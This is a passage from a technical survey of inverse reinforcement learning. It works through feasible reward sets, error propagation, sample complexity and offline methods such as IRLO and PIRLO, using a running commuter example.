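Using the bias term requires a value for $J^* - J_E$. Like $\delta$, this value is not in the demonstrations, so it has to come from separate knowledge of how good the expert is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) assumes this knowledge is available. If the optimal value exceeds an expert's value by at most $\xi$ in every state, the discounted sum of that expert's gaps is also at most $\xi$, which is a linear constraint on the unknown gaps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse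 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar result for experts with softmax noise. When a nearby reward explains the expert's behaviour better than the target reward does, the error from transferring the learned reward grows only by the expert's suboptimality. That framework excludes deterministic experts because it needs the noise to identify the reward.

### Actions the expert never takes

Return to the optimal expert, who plays $a$ twice, and suppose for once that the observer knows $Q^*$ exactly at both of those actions. What does this say about the reward for an action $b$ that the expert passes over in a visited state? Optimality gives $Q^*(s,b) \le Q^*(s,\pi_E(s))$. Put this into the reversed Bellman equation and

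$$r(s,b) \;\le\; Q^*(s,\pi_E(s)) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,b)}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

The reward in $s_1$ has an upper bound of 10 but no lower bound. The true reward of 4 satisfies the bound, but so does −1000, and the expert would behave the same way with either reward.

In $s_0$ the observer does not even know the ceiling, because playing $b$ there leads to $s_2$, a state outside the demonstrations. The ceiling is 7.2 if $s_2$ is worth 2 and −81 if $s_2$ is worth 100. This is the same trade-off as at the commuter's bus stop.

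Metelli and colleagues make the same point using the advantage, which is an action's value minus the value of the state. The advantage is zero for actions the expert plays and at most zero for the others, but we can't tell from observing the expert how far below zero it is. The lack of a lower bound does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the expert's policy is optimal under any reward that satisfies the upper bound. But suppose $a$ becomes unavailable in $s_1$. With the true reward of 4 for $b$, going to $s_1$ is still better, at 3.6 against 1.8. With any reward below 2 for $b$, the agent should go to $s_2$ instead. The demonstrations are compatible with both rewards. Metelli and colleagues mention that we could learn more by watching the same agent in several environments, or by assuming that it chooses at random with probabilities that depend on its Q-values.

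## The set of compatible rewards and how errors in the expert's policy enter it

An observer who cannot tell a reward of 4 from one of −1000 can still work out which rewards remain possible. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues described this feasible reward set exactly and bounded how much it changes when the observer is slightly wrong about the expert's policy or the environment. Their definition covers every state, including unvisited ones. They also let the expert randomize its actions, so $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

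### A test and a recipe

To test a given reward $r$, compute the expert's own values under it. The reward is feasible if and only if, in every state,

$$Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) - V^{\pi_E}(s) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s) > 0,\\ \le 0 & \text{if } \pi_E(a\mid s) = 0.\end{cases}$$

The left side is the advantage. If the expert is deterministic and every inequality is strict, no other policy is optimal.

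This is Ng and Russell's condition in other notation. It can check a reward but doesn't produce one, so Metelli and colleagues also derive an explicit form. A reward is feasible exactly when we can write it as

$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\} + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

for some function $\zeta \ge 0$ and some function $V$ of the state. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for actions the expert never plays and 0 for the others. Any choice of $\zeta$ and $V$ gives a feasible reward.

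A reward is compatible with the expert's policy if $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) = V(s)$ for actions the expert plays and $Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) = V(s) - \zeta(s,a)$ for actions it doesn't, where $\zeta(s,a)$ is a penalty. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy then gives the reward as $r(s,a) = Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q^{\pi_E}(s',\pi_E(s'))]$. The value at the next state is $V(s')$, because it averages only over actions the expert plays there, and none of those carries a penalty.

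For the commuter, who takes the train from the station and would take the bus if she were at the bus stop, the recipe gives back the original table:

| Where, and what she does | $V(s)$ | $\zeta$ | $\gamma V(s')$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, walks to the station | −28 | 0 | −18 | −10 |
| Office, walks to the bus stop | −28 | 13 | −36 | −5 |
| Station, takes the train | −20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
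| Station, takes a taxi | −20 | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| Bus stop, waits for the bus | −40 | 0 | 0 | −40 |
| Bus stop, walks all the way | −40 | 20 | 0 | −60 |

The columns for $V$ and $\zeta$ correspond to the two free choices described in the first section. $V$ determines the shaping, and $\zeta$ determines how bad the unchosen actions are.

Optimality is what keeps the penalty off the played actions. For any expert at all, the optimal values satisfy

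$$r(s,a) = -\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big] + V^*(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big],$$

and here every action has a penalty, the one in square brackets. For the expert's own action the penalty is the expert gap $G_E(s)$. Assuming optimality sets it to zero. If the commuter takes the taxi by mistake, the true penalty on her action is 10, and an observer who knows that the station is worth −20 but leaves the penalty out will conclude that the taxi costs 20 instead of 30.

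### What a wrong policy does to the set

Suppose the observer has only estimates, $\hat\pi_E$ of the policy and $\hat P$ of the transition probabilities, and builds the set from those. Take any reward $r$ in the true set, with its $\zeta$ and $V$. The error-propagation theorem of Metelli and colleagues guarantees that the estimated set contains some $\hat r$ with

$$|r-\hat r|(s,a) \;\le\; \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0,\ \hat\pi_E(a\mid s)>0\} \;+\; \gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|.$$

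The policy part is non-zero only for actions that the observer wrongly believes the expert takes. The dynamics part is the error in the expected value of the next state.

To prove it, we keep the same $V$ and $\zeta$ and rebuild the reward with the estimates. This changes the reward in only two ways. If the observer wrongly believes the expert plays an action, that action loses its penalty, which changes the reward by $\zeta(s,a)$. Replacing $P$ with $\hat P$ changes it by the second term.

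If the observer thinks she takes the taxi when she actually takes the train, the rebuilt reward for the taxi is −20 instead of −30, an error of 10. This $\hat r$ need not be the closest one, since setting both rewards to −25 also makes the taxi optimal and is off by only 5. For the dynamics part, suppose the train fails to run one time in ten, leaving her on the platform to try again, but the observer thinks it always runs. The station is then worth about −22. Because the observer doesn't account for delays, it infers a reward of about −22 for the train instead of −20.

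The bound has no term for the error $\delta$ in the action values because, as the previous section showed, that error doesn't matter when the target is the whole set of compatible rewards. The remaining terms are for errors about which actions are optimal and where actions lead.

Both parts scale with the length of the task. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, neither $\zeta$ nor $V$ exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Metelli and colleagues state the same limits for rewards of either sign, but $\zeta$ can then be twice as large, for instance when the choice is between earning $R_{\max}$ at every step and losing $R_{\max}$ at every step.

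### One action or all of them

Given a true reward, the theorem guarantees that there is an estimated one nearby. It also works in the other direction, from an estimated reward to a true one, but the indicator in the policy part is then 1 for actions that the expert plays but the observer believes it doesn't.

Suppose the taxi also costs 20, and the commuter takes the train on some days and the taxi on others, but the observer has seen only the train. Every reward in the true set makes the two equally good, so the train is optimal under each of these rewards. They therefore all belong to the estimated set too, and the policy part is zero. In general, to remove the policy part in this direction, the observer must identify one action per state that the expert really plays and include no others in the estimated policy.

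The estimated set contains rewards that assign −1000 to the taxi, since the observer thinks the expert never takes it. The true set contains no reward close to these, because the taxi has to tie with the train. To rule them out, the observer has to know every action the expert takes.

A deterministic expert plays one action per state, so observing one of its actions there is the same as observing all of them. A single correct observation in each state therefore removes the policy part of the error in both directions.

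*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022), which adapts the theory to tasks with a fixed number of steps, compares the two directions to recall and precision. Recall means that the estimated set misses no possible true reward, and precision means that it includes no impossible ones. The paper's version of the theorem weights the policy part by the difference between the true and estimated probabilities of an action. This can't be right in general, because any action an optimal expert plays, even one time in a hundred, must be optimal. Falsely believing that the expert plays an action that often therefore removes the whole penalty rather than a hundredth of it.

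### The distance between two sets

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two directions into one number, the Hausdorff distance. With $d(r,\hat r)$ for the largest difference between two rewards in any entry, it is

$$\mathcal{H}(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R}) = \max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}} d(r,\hat r),\;\; \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal R} d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

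Suppose a coin of radius 1 cm lies in the middle of a plate of radius 12 cm. Every point of the coin is on the plate, so the distance from the coin to the plate is zero. But a point on the plate's rim is 11 cm from the coin. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two worst-case distances, 11 cm. For an observer who has seen only the train, the set of compatible rewards is too large, like the plate compared with the coin.

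Because penalties can be arbitrarily large, two feasible sets can be infinitely far apart. The 2023 paper therefore restricts rewards to values between −1 and 1. The proof above then no longer works, because a reward rebuilt with $\hat P$ can fall outside these limits. Metelli and colleagues fix this by scaling the rebuilt reward down until it fits, which does not change which policies are optimal. They then show that the Hausdorff distance is at most proportional to the number of steps times the worst error in the policy and the transition probabilities. The policy error depends only on whether the expert plays an action, not on how often.

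Small errors in the estimates give small errors in the set of compatible rewards, provided that the reward can be any function of state and action. The 2023 paper gives a counterexample for rewards that depend only on the state, which many algorithms assume. The expert's action leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to a bad one, while the alternative leads to each with probability exactly one half. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. If the observer's estimate of the first probability falls slightly below one half, the expert's action is optimal only if the bad state is worth at least as much as the good one. The nearest such reward gives both states 0, so its distance from the true reward is 1. This is the largest possible distance, because the zero reward is in every set of compatible rewards and lies within 1 of any allowed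 reward. If the reward could also depend on the action, a small bonus for the expert's action would be enough to keep it optimal.

### How many samples the set requires

To turn these bounds into amounts of data, both papers assume that the learner can pick any state and action, then see a sampled next state and what the expert would do in the chosen state. This is generous access, as if someone studying the commuter could put her at the bus stop and ask what she would do. The 2021 paper also assumes that the expert is deterministic.

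Under these rules, one query in a state is enough to learn the expert's action there, which reduces the policy part of the error to zero. All further queries are used to estimate where actions lead. This includes actions the expert never takes, because the penalty on them has to offset the value of the states they lead to.

For $S$ states, $A$ actions and accuracy $\epsilon$ in the optimal action values, sampling every pair equally often needs at most about

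$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\gamma')^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, up to logarithmic factors, according to Metelli and colleagues (2021). Here $\gamma'$ is the discount factor of the environment in which someone will later use the reward. With $\gamma'=\gamma$, the effective length of the task enters to the fourth power. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the third, and the 2021 paper leaves open whether the inverse problem is really harder or the analysis is loose. An adaptive variant, TRAVEL, spends its queries where they matter most for the policies that might be optimal. On a chain of six states with ten actions it came close to optimal performance with less than half the samples of uniform sampling, although uniform sampling seemed better when samples were very few.

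The 2023 paper answers a related question with a lower bound. For tasks of $H$ steps, there are problems on which any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + S\Big)$$

samples to get within Hausdorff distance $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability $1-\delta$ (this $\delta$ is a failure probability). If the transition probabilities don't change from step to step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$. Uniform sampling matches both bounds up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case clever sampling gains little.

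In one of the hard problems, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one that the expert doesn't play and that leads to the good state slightly more often. If the expert is optimal, this action must have a slightly lower immediate reward. The learner can't know which action needs the lower reward without sampling all of them.

The extra $S$ inside the brackets appears because the guarantee must cover the whole set of compatible rewards. The 2021 guarantee covers only one reference reward in each set, so $V$ is fixed. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-case reward, so the estimated probabilities must be accurate for every $V$ at once. The lower bound is this high even though the main theorems of the 2023 paper assume the expert's policy is known (an appendix treats the unknown case). It therefore reflects the difficulty of learning the environment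 rather than of learning what the expert wants.

### Keeping the expert optimal with one reward

For someone who needs only a single reward, it is enough that the reward learned from estimated transition probabilities still makes the expert optimal under the true ones. Komanduru and Honorio give a condition for this when the reward depends only on the state and the learner knows the expert's policy.

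Ng and Russell's inequalities have the form $F_{a,i}R \ge 0$, where $F_{a,i}$ is the vector that multiplies the reward $R$. Let $R^*$ be the reward whose absolute values sum to 1 and which satisfies all the inequalities with the margin $\beta$ from the first section. The learner uses estimates $\hat F_{a,i}$ and chooses the reward $\hat R$ with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\|\hat R\|_1$, subject to $\hat F_{a,i}\hat R \ge 1$. If no entry of $\hat F$ is off by more than $\beta/2$, then $\hat R$ makes the expert optimal in the real environment.

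The argument is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in any entry. The estimated inequalities hold for $R^*$ with a margin of at least $\beta-\varepsilon$, so $R^*/(\beta-\varepsilon)$ meets the learner's constraints. The learner's choice is the smallest reward that does, and therefore $\|\hat R\|_1 \le 1/(\beta-\varepsilon)$. Going back to the true $F$ costs at most $\varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1$, which leaves

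$$F_{a,i}\hat R \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta-\varepsilon},$$

and this is non-negative as long as $\varepsilon \le \beta/2$.

An intermediate step of the argument shows that the learned reward keeps the expert optimal whenever $\varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1 \le 1$. This condition doesn't involve $\beta$, which is unknown in practice. The learner can compute $\|\hat R\|_1$ and bound $\varepsilon$ from the number of samples, so it can check the condition after learning the reward. The bound on $\varepsilon$ relies on the strong assumption that every state is reachable from the start in one step with some minimum probability.

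Komanduru and Honorio tested their method on 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and on others with seven of each, where the margin $\beta$ was about 0.003, which makes the factor $1/\beta^2$ in the required number of samples about 100,000. Once the number of samples reached the predicted order of magnitude, their method succeeded almost every time, while Ng and Russell's linear programme, given the same estimates, succeeded far less often. The discount factor was only 0.1, so the agents gave little weight to future rewards, and we can learn little from the experiment about long tasks.

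The 2023 paper shows that the set of *all* rewards with a given margin can change abruptly, or even become empty, after a small change in the transition probabilities. This is in tension with the finding that a margin protects one well-chosen reward, but both results hold because the instability comes from requiring a fixed margin of every reward in the set.

### Too few demonstrations and a shorter horizon

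So far the learner could query the expert in any state. With only a handful of demonstrated state-action pairs, it has no observed action for most states and must use the learned reward to choose actions there. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) ask whether such a learner should use the expert's true discount factor $\gamma_0$. They let the learner infer the reward and train the policy with a smaller $\hat\gamma$, then measure the resulting policy's loss in value under the true reward and $\gamma_0$.

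Their theorem bounds this loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by a sum:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S||\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

$N$ is the number of demonstrated pairs, and $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ is the set of policies that some reward makes optimal at discount $\hat\gamma$. The second term is the error from planning over too short a horizon, and it vanishes at $\hat\gamma=\gamma_0$. The first term is meant to capture overfitting. Xu and colleagues argue that a longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward, so a few demonstrations leave more room for error. If so, an intermediate $\hat\gamma$ is best.

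The planning term is standard, but the overfitting term has problems. The derivation in the appendix ends with $\sqrt{N}$ in the numerator, which would make the bound worse with more data, and the explanation there doesn't resolve the conflict with the theorem. It is also doubtful that $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ grows with $\hat\gamma$. For any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for any other makes it optimal at every discount factor, so under the paper's definition the set already contains every deterministic policy at $\hat\gamma=0$. The number of policies in the set grows only if one fixes in advance which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. The proof therefore doesn't establish the trade-off, though it may well be real.

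The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's linear programme and a maximum-entropy method on four grid tasks with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, and counted the states in which the learned policy disagreed with the expert. In all four tasks, and for every amount of data, the best discount factor was below 0.99. They also held back a fifth of the demonstrations and picked, from 20 random discount factors, the one that best predicted them. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

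The best discount factor was high with the least data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again, which doesn't quite fit the pattern of "less data, shorter horizon". Xu and colleagues explain the high start by saying that a long horizon helps to extend the few observed actions to neighbouring states, and that this outweighs the overfitting. Their explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. The count also measures imitation, and a reward fitted with the wrong discount factor may reproduce the expert's choices and still be outside the feasible set for the right one.

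### Moving the reward to another environment

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues wanted to learn rewards that could be reused under different dynamics. The main limit of the feasible set for this purpose is that the expert's choice of an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how bad the other actions are, as in the two-step example.

Suppose the trains go on strike, so that boarding one leaves the commuter on the platform. Three rewards that explained her behaviour perfectly before the strike now lead to different actions. By her real preferences, she should walk to the station and take a taxi, for a total of $-10 - 27 = -37$, since the bus route still totals −41. A feasible reward that puts the taxi at −300 would have her take the bus instead. The shaped table from the first section, with 80 for the train and 70 for the taxi, does worse, because an agent trained on it boards the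 stationary train forever and collects 80 each time.

Metelli and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one, for the policy the expert would follow there. They consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting because the data contain no information about what the expert would do under the new dynamics.

The assumption is stronger than it may look. If $\zeta$ is zero in the explicit form, only the shaping term remains, and every action is equally good in the original environment. Both this reward and its negative are feasible. One policy can be optimal under both in the new environment only if all policies have the same return there. So any reward that made the agent's choices irrelevant before the change must also make them irrelevant afterwards. Most changes in dynamics, including the strike, violate this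 condition.

A learned reward can still transfer well in practice. In a 3×3 grid with an obstacle in the centre, Metelli and colleagues learned a reward while the obstacle turned the agent back 80% of the time, then reused it with that rate set to 50%, 20% and 0%. The reward led to an optimal policy, while a directly copied policy did worse the more the environments differed. But the algorithm considered only rewards that depended on the state alone, and picked the one with the largest gap between the expert's action and the next best. These two restrictions, which did not come from the expert's behaviour, probably explain the good transfer because they ruled out the shaped rewards that transfer badly.

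## Offline data: when the expert's actions are known only where it went

Most of the sample bounds in the previous section assumed that the learner could put the expert in any state and ask what it would do, which is impossible when working from recordings. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues study a learner that receives two fixed datasets and can collect nothing more. One contains trajectories of a deterministic expert, and the other contains trajectories of an exploratory policy, which takes the expert's actions with positive probability wherever the expert goes and may try other actions too. For the commuter, the second dataset could be a record of how her colleagues get home. Each task lasts $H$ steps, and rewards are not discounted.

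### Dropping the states the expert never visits

Lazzati and colleagues' feasible set is larger than Metelli and colleagues' older one because it requires only that the expert earn the best return from where it starts, rather than act optimally in every state. The two sets are the same if the expert visits every state.

The new definition is a single condition on the expert's return. To get a condition for each state, say that a policy $\bar\pi$ agrees with the expert if it plays the expert's action everywhere on the expert's support, whatever it does elsewhere. The main theorem on the new set then says that a reward belongs to it exactly when

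$$Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi_E(s)) \;\ge\; Q^{\bar\pi}(s,a)$$

for every state $s$ on the support, every action $a$, and every policy $\bar\pi$ that agrees with the expert.

Suppose first that the expert earns the best return. Then, by the performance difference lemma, its action has value $V^*(s)$ in every state $s$ it visits. An agreeing policy that takes this action stays on the support and copies the expert to the end, so it also gets $V^*(s)$. If it starts with another action $a$, it gets at most $Q^*(s,a) \le V^*(s)$.

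For the converse, we assume the inequalities hold. Working backwards from the last step, we can build an agreeing policy that takes the best available action in every state off the support. Changing this policy's action in a single state never helps, by construction off the support and by the inequalities on it, so the policy is optimal. It behaves just like the expert from the start, so the expert also earns the best return.

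The converse requires the inequalities to hold for every policy that agrees with the expert wherever the expert went. If they held only for the expert's own policy, a bad habit at the bus stop could keep a mistake at the office from being detected, as in the first section.

Lazzati and colleagues also show that the new set is the union of the old sets of all the agreeing policies. For example, one commuter would wait for the bus if she were at the bus stop, and another would walk. The first commuter's old set contains only rewards that make waiting at least as good as walking, and the second's contains only rewards that make walking at least as good as waiting. The new set is the same for both and leaves open which option is better.

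This also explains why the old set can't be learned from partial data. If both commuters go to the station every evening, their recordings are identical but their old sets differ. Any set an algorithm computes from the recordings will therefore be wrong for at least one commuter.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the stronger result that a learner can't learn the old feasible set when some action in some state never appears in the data, even if it knows what the expert would do in every state. Two environments that differ only in where that action leads produce the same data but can have different feasible sets. A successful algorithm would have to return a set close to the first and a set close to the second, each with probability above one half, from the same data. If "close" is strict enough, no set is close to both, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than one, and no such algorithm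 exists.

The rewards that are certain to be in the old set are a poor target, because they reveal nothing about the commuter beyond the actions she was seen to take. In a state missing from the data, the observer doesn't know which action the expert would take, so a reward that is feasible in every case has to make all actions there equally good. The observer doesn't know where these actions lead either, so all states at the next step must have the same value. If at least one state is missing at every step, the reward reduces to roughly one number per step. The expert's actions and all actions in missing states earn that number, and the other actions in visited states earn at most that number. (At the first step, the number may depend on the starting state.)

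### An untried door

With the new set, the observer no longer needs to know how the expert acts in states it never visits, but still needs to know the environment. To check that an untaken action is no better than the expert's, even in a visited state, the observer has to know where the untaken action leads and how much reward can be earned from there. The two-world argument therefore also applies to the new set, provided that some policy can reach the states missing from the data.

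Suppose the commuter's office has two doors. She always leaves by the front door, which leads to the station, and takes the train. No one in the data has ever used the back door. To keep the example small, the evening has two steps, and after the first step she can only be at the station or the bus stop.

An observer considers a reward that gives −10 for the front door, −20 for the train, −30 for the taxi, −40 for the bus and −60 for walking home from the bus stop. Under this reward the commuter's evening is worth −30. If the commuter acts optimally, leaving by the back door cannot be worth more than that in total. If the back door leads to the station, the commuter can take the train from there for −20, so the door's own reward is at most −10. If it leads to the bus stop, the best continuation is −40, so the door's own reward can be as high as 10.

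| Reward for the back door | If it leads to the station | If it leads to the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| −10 or less | Feasible | Feasible |
| Above −10, up to 10 | Not feasible | Feasible |
| Above 10 | Not feasible | Not feasible |

Lazzati and colleagues make two sets out of this. Let $\mathcal R_{p'}$ be the new feasible set in an environment with transition probabilities $p'$, and let $p' \sim p$ mean that $p'$ agrees with the true environment $p$ on every state and action that the exploratory policy can produce. Then

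$$\mathcal R^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \sim p} \mathcal R_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal R^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \sim p} \mathcal R_{p'}.$$

The first set contains the rewards feasible in every environment consistent with the data. In the example, these are the rewards in the first row of the table. The second set contains the rewards feasible in at least one such environment, which adds the second row. The true feasible set lies between the two, because the true environment is consistent with the data. If the exploratory policy covers everything, only one environment is consistent with the data, so all three sets are equal.

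No learnable subset of the feasible set is larger than $\mathcal R^\cap$. A larger one would contain a reward that is infeasible in some other environment with the same data. Because the data are the same, an algorithm that returned this reward in the true environment would also return it in the other one, where it is infeasible. The same argument shows that $\mathcal R^\cup$ is the smallest learnable superset.

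In the commuter's original table, the walk to the bus stop had a reward of −5. If the back door leads there and has the same reward, it is worth $-5-40=-45$ in total, so the table is feasible. But the table falls in the second row. The superset contains the commuter's actual preferences along with many others, but the subset excludes them.

### How much data the two sets require

The first algorithm, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), uses the expert's trajectories to record which states the expert visits and what it does there, and the exploratory trajectories to estimate where actions lead. It then treats these estimates as exact and computes the subset and the superset. Both sets are infinite, so in practice the user supplies a candidate reward and the algorithm checks whether it belongs to either set. It does this by computing the highest and lowest values each action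 could have under that reward in any environment consistent with the data.

Lazzati and colleagues measure how accurate the sets are using a distance between two rewards. At each step, they add the average difference on the exploratory data to the largest difference outside it. They then sum over the steps and divide by the largest absolute reward in either. Without this division, the shrunken table from the first section would be close to its own negative, but with it the two are far apart. Outside the data the error can be zero, since both target sets allow for every possible environment there.

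Let $\epsilon$ be the accuracy, $\delta$ the failure probability, and $\rho_E$ the smallest positive probability with which the expert visits any state at a given step. Up to logarithmic factors, IRLO needs at most about

$$\tau_E = \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}}$$

expert trajectories. The accuracy $\epsilon$ doesn't appear. A deterministic expert reveals its action in a state the first time it visits, so the learner only has to see every state on the support once. If the rarest state appears on one evening in a hundred, about 300 evenings are enough to see it with 95% probability. The number can still be huge, because nothing stops $\rho_E$ from being tiny.

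The number of exploratory trajectories does depend on the accuracy. It is at most about

$$\tau_b = \frac{H^3 Z_b \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + S_b\Big) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}},$$

where $Z_b$ counts the combinations of state, action and step that the exploratory policy covers, $S_b$ is the largest number of states it covers at any one step, and $\rho_b$ is the probability of the rarest combination. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the first term, because the learner has to estimate transition probabilities and not just observe a fixed choice.

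If the expert's trajectories are the only data, $Z_b$ becomes the number of state-step pairs the expert visits, which is at most $SH$ for $S$ states. The number of actions drops out of the bound because the target has changed. With no data on the other actions, the learner doesn't try to estimate where they lead, and the subset and superset are further apart. The number of expert trajectories needed depends on the accuracy again, since they now also have to supply the transition estimates.

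A small average error is also a weak guarantee for training an agent. Lazzati and colleagues bound the value lost by optimising the wrong reward, relative to the largest absolute reward, by twice the average distance divided by $\rho_b$. If the rarest combination occurs once in a hundred trajectories, an average distance of 0.01 allows a relative loss of up to 2. The agent may spend its time where the data are sparse, a problem the reward bound in the worked example avoided.

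Another weakness of IRLO is that its estimated subset may contain infeasible rewards. Suppose the back door leads to the bus stop when a gate is open and to the station when it is closed. If the gate is open with probability $q$, the back door's reward can be at most $-10+20q$. Colleagues found the gate open nine of the ten times they used the door, so IRLO estimates the limit as 8. If $q$ is really 0.8, the limit is 6, and IRLO wrongly accepts a reward of 7.

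The second algorithm, PIRLO (P for "pessimistic"), considers a range of environments around the estimated one. It keeps a reward in the subset only if the reward passes in all of them, and leaves it out of the superset only if it fails in all of them. If the range for $q$ is 0.6 to 1, the subset stops at 2 and the superset at 10. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates even with little data, a property they call inclusion monotonicity.

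Checking this exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so PIRLO uses a stricter test. It compares the lowest value the expert's action could have with the highest value the alternative could have, even if no single environment gives both. This makes the subset smaller, and reversing the roles makes the superset larger, so the guarantee still holds. However, the number of exploratory trajectories needed has an additional term, which grows with $H^6/\epsilon^2$ and with one over the probability of the rarest expert action in the exploratory data.

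PIRLO can therefore check a reward that comes from another method. It classifies the reward as almost certainly feasible, almost certainly infeasible, or impossible to judge from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried it on highway driving data with a reward that people can interpret.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how badly a reward fails. A follow-up, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), grades each reward by how much return the expert would lose under it, so a feasible reward scores zero. The paper proves that the feasible set can't be learned efficiently when the state space is large, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but that a given reward can still be graded. With offline data, the grade depends on the unknown environment, so the paper needs a version that allows for this. With a reward of −5 for the back door, the commuter loses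 nothing if the door leads to the bus stop and 5 if it leads to the station, so an observer learns more than from the answer "undecided".

### When the expert's trajectories are the only data

Many applications have no exploratory dataset. Lazzati and colleagues show what happens then, under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". If all the data come from a deterministic expert, every reward in $\mathcal R^\cap$ satisfies

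$$r(s,\pi_E(s)) \;\ge\; r(s,a)$$

in every state the expert visits and for every action $a$. The expert's action must have the highest *immediate* reward.

This is because nobody has tried $a$, so the data are consistent with an environment in which $a$ leads where the expert's action leads. The two futures are then equally good and cancel from the comparison, leaving only the immediate rewards. The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because in another environment $a$ might lead somewhere better. If the bus cost only 15, the back door's reward would have to be at most −15.

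This rules out the explanations that make inverse reinforcement learning worth using. The commuter dislikes the walk to the station more than the walk to the bus stop (−10 against −5), but she accepts it because the train is much better than the bus. No reward in the subset can represent accepting something worse now for something better later. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the method comes close to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward, and has the same limitations.

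This changes if the observer knows where even one unplayed action leads, and it leads to different states from the expert's action or to the same states with different probabilities. The subset then contains rewards that make the unplayed action more attractive in the short run. Once a few colleagues have shown that the back door leads to the bus stop, the limit on its reward rises from −10 to 10, and the commuter's real table enters the subset. The colleagues don't have to be good at getting home, as long as their trajectories show where the door leads.

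The simplest reward in the subset, described in the first section, gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for everything else. It needs no exploratory data. An agent that copies the expert gets a total reward of 0, and any other action in a visited state makes the total negative, whatever state it leads to. Expert-action optimality therefore holds exactly, and no further demonstrations from the same expert could contradict it.

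But this reward still doesn't explain why the commuter acts as she does, and it transfers badly. During the train strike, an agent trained on it boards the stationary train at every step, since boarding still earns 0. In places she never visits, every action earns −1, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

Lazzati and colleagues mention the trivial reward to argue that the expert's observed actions should be enough to produce at least one reward that makes the expert optimal, however little the data cover. They think a good offline method shouldn't demand more coverage than that. Such a reward does exist, but the example also shows that being certainly feasible means little. With data from the expert alone, the observer can't confirm any reward that describes a real trade-off between now and later, so all such rewards lie outside the subset.

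### Pessimism about individual rewards

The coverage requirements they object to come from *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023), which keeps the older definition, with the expert optimal in every state. In its offline setting, some policy generates the states, and for each one the learner also sees either what the expert would do or whether the action taken is one the expert might take.

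Their method starts from the explicit form in the previous section, which builds every feasible reward from a value function $V$ and a penalty $\zeta$ on unplayed actions. The algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, fills in the estimated policy and transition probabilities and then subtracts a further amount $b$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\} + V(s) - \hat{\mathbb E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big] - b(s,a).$$

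The amount $b$ is large enough to cover the estimation error, so with high probability $\hat r$ is nowhere above the true reward $r$ with the same $V$ and $\zeta$. This amount shrinks as the action is observed more often, and is of the order of $H$ for an action that never appears in the data.

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between $r$ and $\hat r$ by how much they change the value of a chosen evaluation policy, averaged over the states that policy visits. The natural choice is the expert. Suppose the distance is at most $\epsilon$, and let $\hat\pi$ be optimal for $\hat r$. Writing $J(\pi;r)$ for the return of $\pi$ under reward $r$, we get

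$$J(\pi_E;r) \;\le\; J(\pi_E;\hat r)+\epsilon \;\le\; J(\hat\pi;\hat r)+\epsilon \;\le\; J(\hat\pi;r)+\epsilon.$$

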